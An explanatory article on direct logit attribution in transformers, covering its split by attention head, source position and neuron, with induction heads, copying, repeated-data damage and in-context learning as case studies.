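# Splitting direct logit attribution by attention head, source position and neuron

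## How one output score is split by head, source position and neuron

Transformers, the neural networks behind almost all current language models, give a score to every word or word-piece that could come next. Each score is the sum of positive and negative amounts contributed by hundreds or thousands of internal parts. Direct logit attribution computes how much each part contributes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what computation a trained network performs, mostly use it to decide which few parts to examine more closely.

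A coarse breakdown assigns a contribution to each attention head (a unit that brings in information from elsewhere in the text) and each MLP layer (a unit that processes information in place). A finer breakdown divides each head's contribution among the positions it drew on, and each MLP layer's contribution among its neurons.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each position in a text, the model outputs one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit changes none of them. A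 token whose logit is 1.25 higher than another's is about 3.5 times as probable.

The model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector of 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2. Each layer in turn computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream, and each token position has its own residual stream.

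Attention heads are the only parts of the model that move information between positions. At a given position, the destination, a head assigns a weight to that position and to every earlier one. These are the source positions, and their weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. The head computes a vector from the residual stream at each source position and adds the weighted average of these vectors to the residual stream at the destination. One set of parameters, the QK circuit (for "query" and "key"), determines the weights, and a separate set, the OV circuit (for "output" and "value"), determines the vector computed from each source position.

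Textbook descriptions usually concatenate the results of all heads in a layer and multiply them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that splitting this matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its own block and summing the products gives the same answer. Each head therefore makes a separate addition to the residual stream, so its share of the output score can be measured. By convention, head 10.7 is head 7 in layer 10, with both numbers starting from zero.

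A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the residual stream, then multiplies a fixed output vector by that number and adds the result back to the stream.

After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream, rescaling it to a standard size. Each vocabulary token has a vector called its unembedding direction, and the token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the normalised residual stream.

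### From the logit lens to a sum over components

The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) popularized reading intermediate states through the unembedding, a method it named the logit lens. Nostalgebraist took the residual stream partway through GPT-2 and applied the unembedding directly, skipping the remaining layers. The output was often readable. Given "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top prediction at an intermediate layer completed the word as "autoreceptor", and in later layers it settled on "autoregressive". In other cases the right answer appeared only in the last few layers, as in a sentence whose correct continuation repeated the earlier word "plasma".

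*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. It attributes this to drift, meaning that different layers may represent the same feature differently. Even where the logit lens works, it shows only a running total of the output score, not which parts of the model changed it.

Elhage and colleagues took the next step. They presented their approach as a relative of the logit lens that stops treating the residual stream as the thing to study. Since the stream is a sum, one can project each term separately. Write $x$ for the final residual stream at the position from which the model predicts, $e$ for the embedding there, $a_h$ for the output of head $h$ and $m_l$ for the output of MLP layer $l$:

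$$x = e + \sum_h a_h + \sum_l m_l$$

Now take two candidate tokens, $y$ and $y'$, and let $d$ be the unembedding direction of $y$ minus that of $y'$. Normalisation divides $x$ by a scale $\rho$ and multiplies each dimension by a learned constant, which one can fold into $d$. The logit difference, meaning the logit of $y$ minus the logit of $y'$, is then

$$\text{logit}(y) - \text{logit}(y') = \frac{d\cdot e + \sum_h d\cdot a_h + \sum_l d\cdot m_l}{\rho}$$

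Each term on the right, divided by $\rho$, is one component's direct contribution. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) presents this sum and its refinements in one notation.

Because the equation is an identity, a correct implementation must reproduce the model's own output, so comparing the two is a good test for bugs. Gao and Gao (2026) ran this check on every prompt in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. Each prompt gave the model a dozen sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label such as "foo" or "bar", and one more sentence to label. The sum over components matched the model's own margin between the two labels with a mean error of 0.045 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of logit differences) in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 nats in SmolLM3-3B. The remaining error probably comes from running the models in a 16-bit number format. Gao and Gao warn that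 an exact match shows only that the components add up to the output, and is not evidence that anyone has identified the right mechanism.

Wendler (2024) explains in *Direct logit attribution* that if a head outputs $a$, the logits contain $a$ passed through the unembedding, plus whatever the later layers compute from $a$, also passed through the unembedding. Direct logit attribution counts only the first term. A head in layer 3 may therefore score close to zero even if its output is what a head in layer 20 uses to produce the answer.

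Gao and Gao's results in Qwen3-4B show how far a head's direct contribution can fall short of its total effect. They identified "reader" heads, mostly in layers 21 to 29, that collect the matching labels from the prompt. When they changed the prompt so that the other label became correct, the margin swung by 1.33 nats. The readers' direct contributions accounted for 0.36 of that, and attention in layers 30 to 35 for 1.12. Yet in a separate experiment on shorter prompts, transplanting the outputs of just twenty readers from the altered prompt into the original one reproduced about 60% of the whole change. They estimate that only about a third of the readers' output goes straight to the logits. Later heads and MLP layers process the rest, and the attribution assigns the result to those later components.

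### A head's contribution, source position by source position

A head's output is already a weighted sum, so its direct contribution splits without any further assumption. At source position $j$ the head takes the normalised residual stream, multiplies it by its value matrix $W_V$ to get a value vector $v_j$, and multiplies that by its output matrix $W_O$. Call the result $o_j$, the OV output at $j$. With $\alpha_j$ for the attention weight on $j$, the head's output is the sum of $\alpha_j o_j$ over all source positions. Substituting this into the component sum gives the direct contribution of head $h$ from source position $j$:

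$$c_{h,j} = \frac{\alpha_j\,(d\cdot o_j)}{\rho}$$

A source position's contribution to the score is therefore the head's attention weight on that position multiplied by an OV term. The OV term is the effect on the score of what the head writes from that position per unit of attention. Attention weights are never negative, so the OV term determines whether the position raises or lowers the score.

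A large attention weight is weak evidence that a head contributes to the answer. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, illustrate this with a question whose answer is "Yuki" and a context that mentions the Eiffel Tower. One head puts 0.30 of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but contributes almost nothing, because its OV output there is orthogonal to the answer's unembedding direction. Another head puts only 0.08 of its attention there and contributes 1.3. A method that ranks heads by attention would wrongly pick the first head.

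This split takes little compute and needs only one run of the model on the prompt. The pseudocode in *Who is In Charge?* (2025) first maps the unembedding direction back through each head's output matrix, which gives a vector the size of a value vector. It then takes one dot product per source position, so it never builds the full-size vector $o_j$. In many recent models, several heads share one set of value vectors (Qwen3-4B has 32 heads per layer but only 8 such sets). The formula still applies unchanged, because each head has its own attention weights and output matrix.

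The split by source position is implicit in the algebra of Elhage and colleagues, who wrote a head's output as an attention-weighted sum over positions. In May 2023, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues wrote out each source position's contribution to a logit, layer by layer and head by head, in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) later presented the split as an extension of direct logit attribution in *Summing Up The Facts*. They called it "DLA by source token" and used it to distinguish between what a head takes from a sentence's subject and what it takes from the rest.

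That name can mislead, because by the middle of the network the residual stream at a position holds much more than the token that stood there. Earlier heads have moved information in from other positions. Ferrando and colleagues give a small example in which the model predicts "time". The residual stream at the position of "upon" contributes 10 to the logit, and the stream at the next position contributes 4. If "upon" makes up half of the content at its own position and a quarter of the content at the next, the input word "upon" contributes 5 plus 1, or 6. Their method estimates these proportions layer by layer. They tested versions with and without mixing on sentences where grammar determines which earlier word should decide the prediction. Both versions identified that word more reliably than gradient-based and deletion-based methods did, and the version that accounts for mixing did better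 when the word was far from the prediction. Chughtai and colleagues similarly warn that their own technique, which they consider mostly sensible for the short prompts they used, may mislead in long ones.

The formula also takes the attention weights as given. Elhage and colleagues suggest picturing two runs, where the first records every attention pattern and the second reuses them. In an attention-only model, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens. The split describes this second run, so it doesn't explain why a head attended to position $j$, which depends on the QK circuit. A token whose only effect was to shift a head's attention to another position is assigned no share of the score.

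Summing over groups of positions is often more useful than looking at them singly. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, study prompts in which the system instructions conflict with the user's, such as "answer in English" and "answer in French". For each head, they total the contributions from the system instructions and those from the user's text, both measured on the first token of the reply. Where the user's total is clearly larger, they scale up the head's value vectors at the system positions and scale down those at the user positions. Because a head's output is linear in its value vectors, changing the value at one position doesn't affect the other positions' contributions. Changing an attention weight would affect them all, because the weights must sum to 1. On one set of conflicting prompts, the edits raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B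 obeyed the system instruction from 6.8% to 83.5%. This is decent evidence that the split finds heads worth editing, but weaker evidence about the direct path in particular, since the edited values also feed every later layer.

### An MLP layer's contribution, neuron by neuron

The neuron version is simpler, because nothing moves between positions. If neuron $n$ has activation $g_n$ and output vector $w_n$, the layer's output is the sum of $g_n w_n$ over its neurons, plus a constant bias vector in models that have one. The neuron's direct contribution is

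$$c_n = \frac{g_n\,(d\cdot w_n)}{\rho}$$

Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) point out in *Every Component is a Lookup* that attention and MLP layers both output a weighted sum of vectors, over source positions in attention and over neurons in MLPs. A neuron's output vector is fixed in the model's weights, whereas a head's OV output depends on the prompt through the residual stream at the source position. For a given pair of candidate tokens, $d\cdot w_n$ is therefore a constant of the model, and the prompt determines only the multiplier and the overall scale $\rho$.

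The sum includes only activations at the predicting position. A neuron that fires three words earlier can affect the prediction only through an attention head, so the attribution counts its effect as part of that head's contribution.

### A worked example

A toy model has one head that attends to three positions, one MLP layer with three neurons, and no biases. Let $d$ be the difference between the unembedding directions of two candidate tokens. The "projection" of a vector is its dot product with $d$. The normalisation scale is 2.

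| Part | Attention weight or activation | Projection | Product | Divided by 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head, source position 1 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.40 | 0.700 |
| Head, source position 2 | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.20 | −0.100 |
| Head, source position 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Neuron 1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.20 | 0.600 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.30 | −0.150 |
| Neuron 3 | −0.1 | 1.0 | −0.10 | −0.050 |
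| Embedding | | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| Total | | | 2.50 | 1.250 |

Before the division the head adds 1.25, the neurons 0.8 and the embedding 0.45, for a total of 2.5. After it, the logit difference is 1.25, of which the head supplies 0.625, exactly half. (That the head's figure before division equals the final logit difference is a coincidence of the numbers.)

Neuron 3 has the largest projection of the three neurons but the smallest effect, because its activation is close to zero. That activation is also slightly negative, so the effect has the opposite sign to the projection. The head's 0.625 combines contributions of opposite sign, since position 1 favors the first token and position 2 weakly disfavors it.

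The logit difference after deleting the head may not be 0.625, because the later MLP layer computes its activations from a residual stream that includes the head's output. Neuron 1 may reach 3.0 only because of that output. Deleting the head would also change the normalisation scale.

### Conventions that change the figures

Two people can run this calculation on the same model and prompt and report different numbers without either having made a mistake.

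The most common reason is the choice of $d$. A single token's unembedding direction measures only the contribution to that token's logit, which can be large even when the head barely changes any probability. This happens, for example, if a head adds 3.0 to the logit of "Paris", 3.0 to that of "Rome" and 2.9 to that of the average token. The logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" gives this head a score of 0. Chughtai et al. and Chen et al. instead subtract the average over the whole vocabulary, which gives it 0.1.

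The logit difference is the sharpest of the three when there is an obvious rival answer, but it removes everything the two candidates share. Chughtai and colleagues point this out for a well-known task in which the model must choose between two names. Comparing the names isolates how the model picks the right one, but doesn't show how it came to predict a name at all.

The split also has to account for normalisation. Older models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies each dimension by a learned constant and adds a learned bias. Many newer ones use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square. As Elhage and colleagues explain, everything except the division is a fixed linear operation (plus a constant) that can be merged into the neighbouring weights. The division is hard to split between components because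 its scale depends on the whole residual stream, and so on every component. This is usually handled by taking the scale from the actual run and treating it as a constant, which is called frozen normalisation. The contributions then add up exactly, but they can be misleading about what would happen if a component changed.

Published formulas do not always make clear how they treat LayerNorm. Chughtai and colleagues write the contribution as LayerNorm applied to the component's own output. Read literally, that would rescale each component by its own size, and the parts would no longer sum to the logit. Their footnote about reducing LayerNorm to a scaling factor suggests they meant the frozen version. Chen and colleagues write that version out explicitly, dividing each component by the standard deviation of the full residual stream. Zeng and colleagues say they ignore layer normalisation, and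 the formula in Gema and colleagues has no normalisation term. For ranking heads at a single position, dropping the scale is harmless because every head shares it. Dropping LayerNorm's learned constants is riskier, because they stretch some dimensions more than others and can change the ranking.

Biases can also distort the split by source position, though this is a smaller matter. In some models, including GPT-2, each value vector includes a constant bias. Because attention weights sum to 1, the bias adds the same amount to the head's output whatever the attention pattern. Suppose 0.5 of every projection in the worked example came from this bias. The head's total before division would still be 1.25, but 0.5 of it would come from the bias, and the positions would contribute 1.05, −0.30 and 0 instead of 1.40, −0.20 and 0.05. Ferrando and colleagues keep the bias terms separate in their derivation,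 so they can be reported separately. Chen and colleagues centre the values before they divide a head's credit among positions, so their figures may differ from those given by the plain formula. A bias that an attention layer adds once for all its heads belongs to no individual head.

Many recent models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use gated MLP layers. An ordinary neuron applies an activation function to one dot product with the residual stream. A gated neuron computes two dot products, applies the function to one and multiplies the result by the other. The formula for $c_n$ still holds if $g_n$ is this product. With the usual activation functions (ReLU and GELU), an ordinary neuron's activation barely goes below zero, so it nearly always pushes the logit difference in the same direction. A gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative, so the same neuron may increase the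 logit difference on one prompt and decrease it on another.

Some models, such as Gemma 3, apply a further normalisation to each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. A calculation that starts from the raw output of a head or neuron therefore gets the size of its contribution wrong. To correct this, the calculation can freeze the extra scale too, replacing $d$ with $\gamma_l \odot d / \rho_l$ and proceeding as before. Here $\rho_l$ is the block's scale, $\gamma_l$ is its learned constants, and $\odot$ multiplies dimension by dimension. All heads in a layer share the same correction, but it differs between layers, so omitting it distorts comparisons across layers most.

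### Reading the weights without a prompt

Everything so far uses activations from a particular run. A related method uses only the weights. The two are easy to confuse because both end by projecting onto unembedding directions.

Multiplying together the embedding matrix, a head's value and output matrices and the unembedding matrix gives a table of how much attending to each possible source token would raise or lower the logit of every possible next token. Elhage and colleagues note that with a vocabulary of about 50,000, the table has about 2.5 billion entries per head. They compiled such tables for models with a single attention layer and no MLP layers, where the residual stream at a source position contains little besides the token's embedding. In a deep model the residual stream contains much more, so the table describes the head's response to an input it may never receive. The table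 also doesn't show how much the head attends to each token.

Chughtai and colleagues use a method that falls in between. They take the actual residual stream at the last token of a sentence's subject, run it through a head's OV circuit with the attention weight set to 1 instead of its actual value, and see which tokens score highest.

Reading the weights alone loses much less information for neurons. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so projecting it onto all the unembedding directions gives a complete list of the tokens the neuron directly promotes and suppresses. The list leaves out the activation, so it doesn't show when the neuron fires, how strongly or, in a gated model, with which sign.

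## How induction heads copy an earlier token

Direct attribution is least misleading when little computation follows a head's output. In a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP layers, a head's direct contribution is its whole effect. Elhage and colleagues trained such models and worked out what their heads do. They then added a second attention layer and discovered induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying the token that came next the first time. An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer, but the direct split doesn't include this indirect effect in the earlier head's contribution.

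### One attention layer

A model with no attention at all can only look up the current token's embedding and apply the unembedding. The best it can learn is which token usually follows which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Larger models keep this direct path, and each attention head adds a term to it. Let $i$ be the predicting position, and let $t_j$ be a vector with a 1 for the token at position $j$ and 0 everywhere else. Leaving out biases and normalisation,

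$$\text{logits} = W_U W_E\,t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} \alpha^h_{ij}\; W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\,t_j$$

where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, $W_U$ the unembedding matrix, and $\alpha^h_{ij}$ the weight that head $h$ puts on position $j$. Elhage and colleagues call this a path expansion, because each term follows one route from an input token to the logits.

The four matrices in a head's term multiply to give the table of source and output tokens described earlier. In a deep model that table is only a rough guide, but here it is exact because the heads read only token embeddings; these models supply position information only to the queries and keys. With the attention patterns frozen, a source token's contribution to a logit is its table entry times the attention weight.

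The QK circuit gives a second table, with a score for each pair of destination token and source token. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights, so a source token with a high score can still get a low weight if another token in the text scores higher. Together, the two tables describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, patterns in which a source token somewhere earlier in the text and the current token together make a third token more likely. For example, "Israel" … "K" → "nes" begins to spell "Knesset", the name of the Israeli parliament. Readers who don't know the word won't recognize the pattern, and Elhage and colleagues suggest typing such fragments into a search engine to see how it completes them.

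Dividing the work between two tables produces a characteristic error. Suppose one head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK table makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV table makes "keep" raise both "mind" and "bay". Neither table links "in" to "mind". The head must therefore also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". To put invented numbers on it, let "keep" add 4 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to that of "bay" per unit of attention:

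| Text so far | Attention on "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| keep … in | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| keep … at | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The current token changes the size of both contributions but never their ratio, so this head favors "mind" either way. If the model gets "at bay" right, the preference for "bay" comes from another head or from the direct path. Elhage and colleagues found errors of this kind throughout the tables. They guess that the arrangement still helps the model more than it hurts, though they didn't measure how much it reduces prediction accuracy.

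### Most of these heads copy

Most heads in the one-layer models devote much of their capacity to copying, which means that attending to a token raises that token's logit. The QK circuit limits this to places where the token would plausibly fit. Some copying is less literal. For example, a vocabulary may contain " Ralph" with a leading space as one token but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". When the current token is "R", certain heads attend to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

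An OV table has 2.5 billion entries, too many to read, so Elhage and colleagues summarized it by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of the table is a weighted group of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. A positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that the tokens in the group raise the logits of those same tokens. A copying head's eigenvalues should be mostly positive, whereas a random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in one model copy, which agreed with what Elhage and colleagues saw when they inspected the tables directly. Each head works internally with vectors of only 64 numbers, so the table's nonzero eigenvalues are those of a 64-by-64 matrix and take little compute to find.

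The test can fail because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some token lower its own logit. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, the matrix with rows (−1, 5) and (−1, 4) has eigenvalues of about 2.6 and 0.4, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues treat positive eigenvalues only as strong evidence of copying on average.

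### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

Heads in a second attention layer read a residual stream that the first layer has already changed. A first-layer head can affect a later head's queries and keys, which together determine where the later head attends, or its values, which determine what it writes. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues took apart, the interaction that mattered most ran through the keys, from a first-layer head that attends mainly to the previous token. (They later found a bug in the software behind their diagram of these interactions. The corrected version shows that two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.)

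The tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". If a text has already mentioned "Dursley" and has now reached "D", "urs" for the second time, the model has to predict "ley". The usual notation for this is [A][B] … [A] → [B], where A is "urs" and B is "ley".

1. At the first "ley", the previous-token head attends one position back and copies "urs" into the residual stream. That position now holds both the token "ley" and a record that "urs" came before it.
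2. At the second "urs", the induction head computes a query from the current token. Its keys come from the records of preceding tokens, so the best match is the position of the first "ley", and the head attends there.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies the token at that position, which raises the logit of "ley".

If the text contains no earlier match, the head attends to the first token and has almost no effect. A one-layer model can't run this procedure because its attention score between two positions depends only on the tokens at those positions, not on the tokens just before them.

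Elhage and colleagues checked the account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where statistics about which words go together don't help. The heads still attended to the right places. As the account requires, the eigenvalues were strongly positive both for the matrix that matches queries to keys in step 2 and for the OV circuit in step 3. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a more direct test in a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). In a similar two-layer model, Redwood replaced the previous-token head's attention with exact attention to the previous token. This recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing the head. A simple rule for the induction head (attend to the first token and to exact matches) recovered about 65%, and letting the rule match two preceding tokens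 recovered another 10%. These idealised rules therefore explain nearly all of the previous-token head's effect on performance, but leave about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained.

Direct attribution sees only some of this:

| Step | Where the head writes or reads | What the direct split reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token head records "urs" | Writes at the first "ley" | Nothing |
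| Induction head finds the match | Reads keys from the first "ley" | An attention weight, taken as given |
| Induction head copies "ley" | Writes at the second "urs" | A large positive contribution from the first "ley" |

The last row is correct and useful. The first row is empty because the attribution covers only what heads write at the predicting position, and the previous-token head contributes to the copying at a different position. That head also writes at the second "urs", recording that "D" came before, so the attribution will give it a figure, but one unrelated to its part in the copying. The first "urs" also gets no share for its part in the match, although changing it to another word would break the match and therefore the prediction.

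Gradient-based methods, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, may fail at the same point. Elhage and colleagues note that when an induction head puts nearly all its attention on one position, its softmax is saturated, so a small change in the key barely changes the attention.

In a two-layer model, a source position may also hold content that the first layer moved there from other positions. To measure how much this matters, Elhage and colleagues froze every attention pattern and reran the model while limiting how many heads information could pass through in succession. Allowing routes through two heads instead of one improved predictions only slightly, so for this model it is safe to read a contribution "from the first 'ley'" as a contribution from the token itself. The researchers expected routes through multiple heads to matter more in larger models.

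Olsson and colleagues describe a second way of building an induction head, which GPT-2 seems to use. Unlike the models above, GPT-2 adds position information to the residual stream. An earlier head attends from the second "urs" to the first and copies over its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one to find "ley". Here the earlier head does write at the predicting position, but its direct contribution to the logits doesn't measure its role in the copying, which is to give the induction head the position it needs.

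### Attribution by source token in a 13-billion-parameter model

Weights are much harder to interpret in models with MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behavior on repeated random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output raises the attended token's logit (copying).

The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head puts on the correct earlier positions when a sequence of 25 random tokens is repeated four times. The copying score is a form of direct attribution. The head is run on 25 random tokens, its output is projected through the unembedding, the mean logit is subtracted, and negative values are discarded. The score is the attended token's share of the remaining increase across all tokens in the sample, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

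To examine individual heads, they also computed the full split by source position, more than a year before the papers that presented it as a separate method. A footnote describes essentially the calculation derived earlier, with each logit measured relative to the average over the vocabulary. An interactive display let readers select a word and see which earlier tokens contributed to it through a given head.

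They showed three heads from a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters:

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The literal copying head, in layer 21, behaves much like an induction head in a two-layer model. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, it promotes repetitions of "Dursley", "Potters" and "a small son" by attending to where the phrase occurred earlier.

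For the pattern-matching head, Olsson and colleagues wrote lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple snake: 2". The number depends on whether the first word is a month or a color and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. From the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category, against the quarter or so that one would expect if it ignored the categories. It often skipped lines that shared a word with the current one but belonged to a different category. (Anyone wanting to look at this head in context should know that the paper's table puts it in layer 8 and the text in layer 26.)

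The translation head is in layer 7. Olsson and colleagues gave the model the same sentence in English, French and German. As the model works through the German, the head attends to the English or French word whose meaning should come next, jumping back and forth where the languages order their words differently. Its attention pattern suggests that it does most of the translation. However, when the head attends to the right word, it doesn't always directly raise the logit of the correct translation, although its direct contributions favor the right words over the whole text.

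Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process the head's output further, which is plausible for a head with more than 30 layers after it. If the head attends to "temple" in an English sentence and writes information about the word's meaning, that would help a later layer produce the German word, but the output needn't point in the direction of any particular German token. The low copying score is consistent with this explanation but not decisive, because they mistakenly left the start-of-text token out of the copying test and report that some heads got anomalously low scores without one. They ran no ablations on their large models, so they did not test whether removing the translation head made the translation worse. The same difficulty arises with heads that retrieve an answer from a long document without copying it word for word.

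In the small attention-only models, induction heads form in the last layer, so their output can reach the logits only by the direct path. In the 24-layer and 40-layer models, most induction heads form in the first half of the network, and later layers can process their output further. Ranking heads by direct contribution in deep models will therefore tend to favor late heads that copy tokens literally over early heads whose output needs this further processing.

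### Models that have lost the ability to copy

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) tried to use direct attribution to find out why certain two-layer attention-only models had become bad at copying. They learned little from it, even though direct attribution ought to work in such models if it works anywhere.

Hernandez and colleagues trained language models on mostly unique text plus a small portion repeated many times. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made an 800-million-parameter model perform about as well as one half its size. Copying degraded most, as they found by giving models the first paragraph of Harry Potter 11 times over. When 3% of the training data consisted of repeats, at the most harmful number of repetitions, models did as badly on this test as ordinary models with a third of the parameters. On general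 text, the same training reduced their effective size by at most 15%. Prefix-matching scores also fell, on average by as much as if the models were 32% smaller. The researchers suspect that memorizing the repeated text uses up capacity that would otherwise go to general mechanisms such as induction heads.

They then compared damaged and undamaged small models token by token. In the one-layer models, the undamaged model is clearly better at predicting repeated names. In the two-layer models the difference is less obvious, and the damaged model is sometimes slightly ahead, but on a few tokens it does far worse:

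| Token to predict | Undamaged model | Model trained on repeated data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "ley" in the second "Dursley" | 92% | 10% |
| "leys" in the second "Dursleys" | 44% | 4.9% |
| "ley" in "unDursleyish" | 68% | 0.4% |

Hernandez and colleagues used logit attribution to look for the cause of the gap between the two models. In the damaged model, the induction head might contribute less, or other heads might contribute more and outweigh it. They split the logits by head for both models on two copies of the paragraph and saw weak signs of both effects, with other heads looking more active in the damaged model. They concluded that per-token losses made the damage easier to understand than logit attribution did.

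The two methods measure different things, which probably explains much of this. A per-token loss is a single number that combines the effects of all the heads and the competition from every other candidate token. Attribution splits the same prediction into one contribution per head, so comparing two models means comparing two sets of contributions, and the heads in one model may not correspond to heads in the other. Attribution is most useful for a narrow question about one prediction by one model. Losses are a better starting point for choosing which predictions to study.

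### How much in-context learning is copying?

Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text in the prompt to predict later text. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 early in training, just as induction heads appeared. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all of the difference.

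Like direct attribution, those removals don't measure how a head affects later heads' attention patterns. Olsson and colleagues zeroed a head's output but kept every later head's attention pattern from the intact model. In an attention-only model, this amounts to subtracting from the logits every term that passes through the head. A previous-token head would look unimportant by this measure because the induction head's attention stays the same. The experiment establishes that small models rely on what induction heads write. For large models, Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was mainly correlational.

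Later work distinguishes two things that "in-context learning" covers. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head's output encodes which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as giving a country's capital. To find these heads, they averaged each head's output over normal prompts, inserted the average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how far this restored the right answer.

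The top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads barely overlap, and in seven of the models they don't overlap at all. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads, accuracy on tasks with ten worked examples fell about as much as when they removed random heads, at least in models above a billion parameters. Accuracy fell much more when they removed function-vector heads but kept the top induction heads. On the older measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens, induction heads mattered more in most of the larger models. The 2022 result was therefore right about what it measured, but literal repetition contributes a great deal to that measure, which is a poor guide to learning from examples.

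Some function-vector heads began training as induction heads, but no function-vector heads turned into induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps models develop the more abstract mechanism. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this idea by removing the training incentive to copy. They trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same text. For one of them, they excluded from the training loss any token that completed a repeated sequence of two or more tokens, which was 31.7% of all tokens. These tokens remained in the model's input.

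The modified model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Yet on tasks where the answer normally has to come from the model's own knowledge, it learned to answer from examples at about the same point in training. It did better than the ordinary model on 13 of the 22 such tasks with a statistically significant difference. Function-vector heads also still formed. These results count against the idea that a model must become good at copying before it can learn to answer from examples.

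An earlier version of the study, the February 2026 preprint *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues), gives scores by task. The copying-deprived model was better than the ordinary model at naming capitals (42.3% against 29.6%) but much worse at classifying sentiment (15.8% against 64.1%). A sentiment task has only a few possible labels, so the right one has usually appeared among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues removed every example that shared the target answer, the copying-deprived model scored higher on 26 of 28 tasks. Part of what looked like learning from examples in the ordinary model was therefore label copying. Label copying can itself be indirect, since most of the output of Gao and Gao's reader heads passed through later components first.

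The training experiment was limited to one model size and fairly short training, and the treated model could still copy to some extent. In a stricter version, Sahin and colleagues also excluded tokens that merely resembled a repetition, 52.5% of the total. That model won on only 7 of 24 tasks in the ordinary test, but on 16 of 26 when the target answer was removed from the examples. Excluding half of all tokens also removes much useful training signal besides copying, so it is hard to know what caused the decline.

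The most practical finding for attribution is that some heads in the copying-deprived model still showed the prefix-matching attention pattern but copied less reliably. Sahin and colleagues projected the outputs of the ten strongest through the unembedding and found the attended token among the promoted ones less often than in the ordinary model. Ablating the heads one at a time showed that six of the ten lowered the probability of the right token, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model. Yin and Steinhardt's induction score, like many others in use, measures only attention, so it would count all ten as induction heads.

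## Which heads write the name in indirect object identification

In indirect object identification (IOI), a model has to finish an incomplete sentence. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". Copying earlier tokens isn't enough, because both names have already appeared and the wrong one has appeared twice, so the model has to select which name to copy.

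Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, performs indirect object identification. They generated sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 first names, and varied the order of the names so that position alone never revealed the answer. Across 100,000 sentences, the mean logit difference between the right name and the wrong one was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases.

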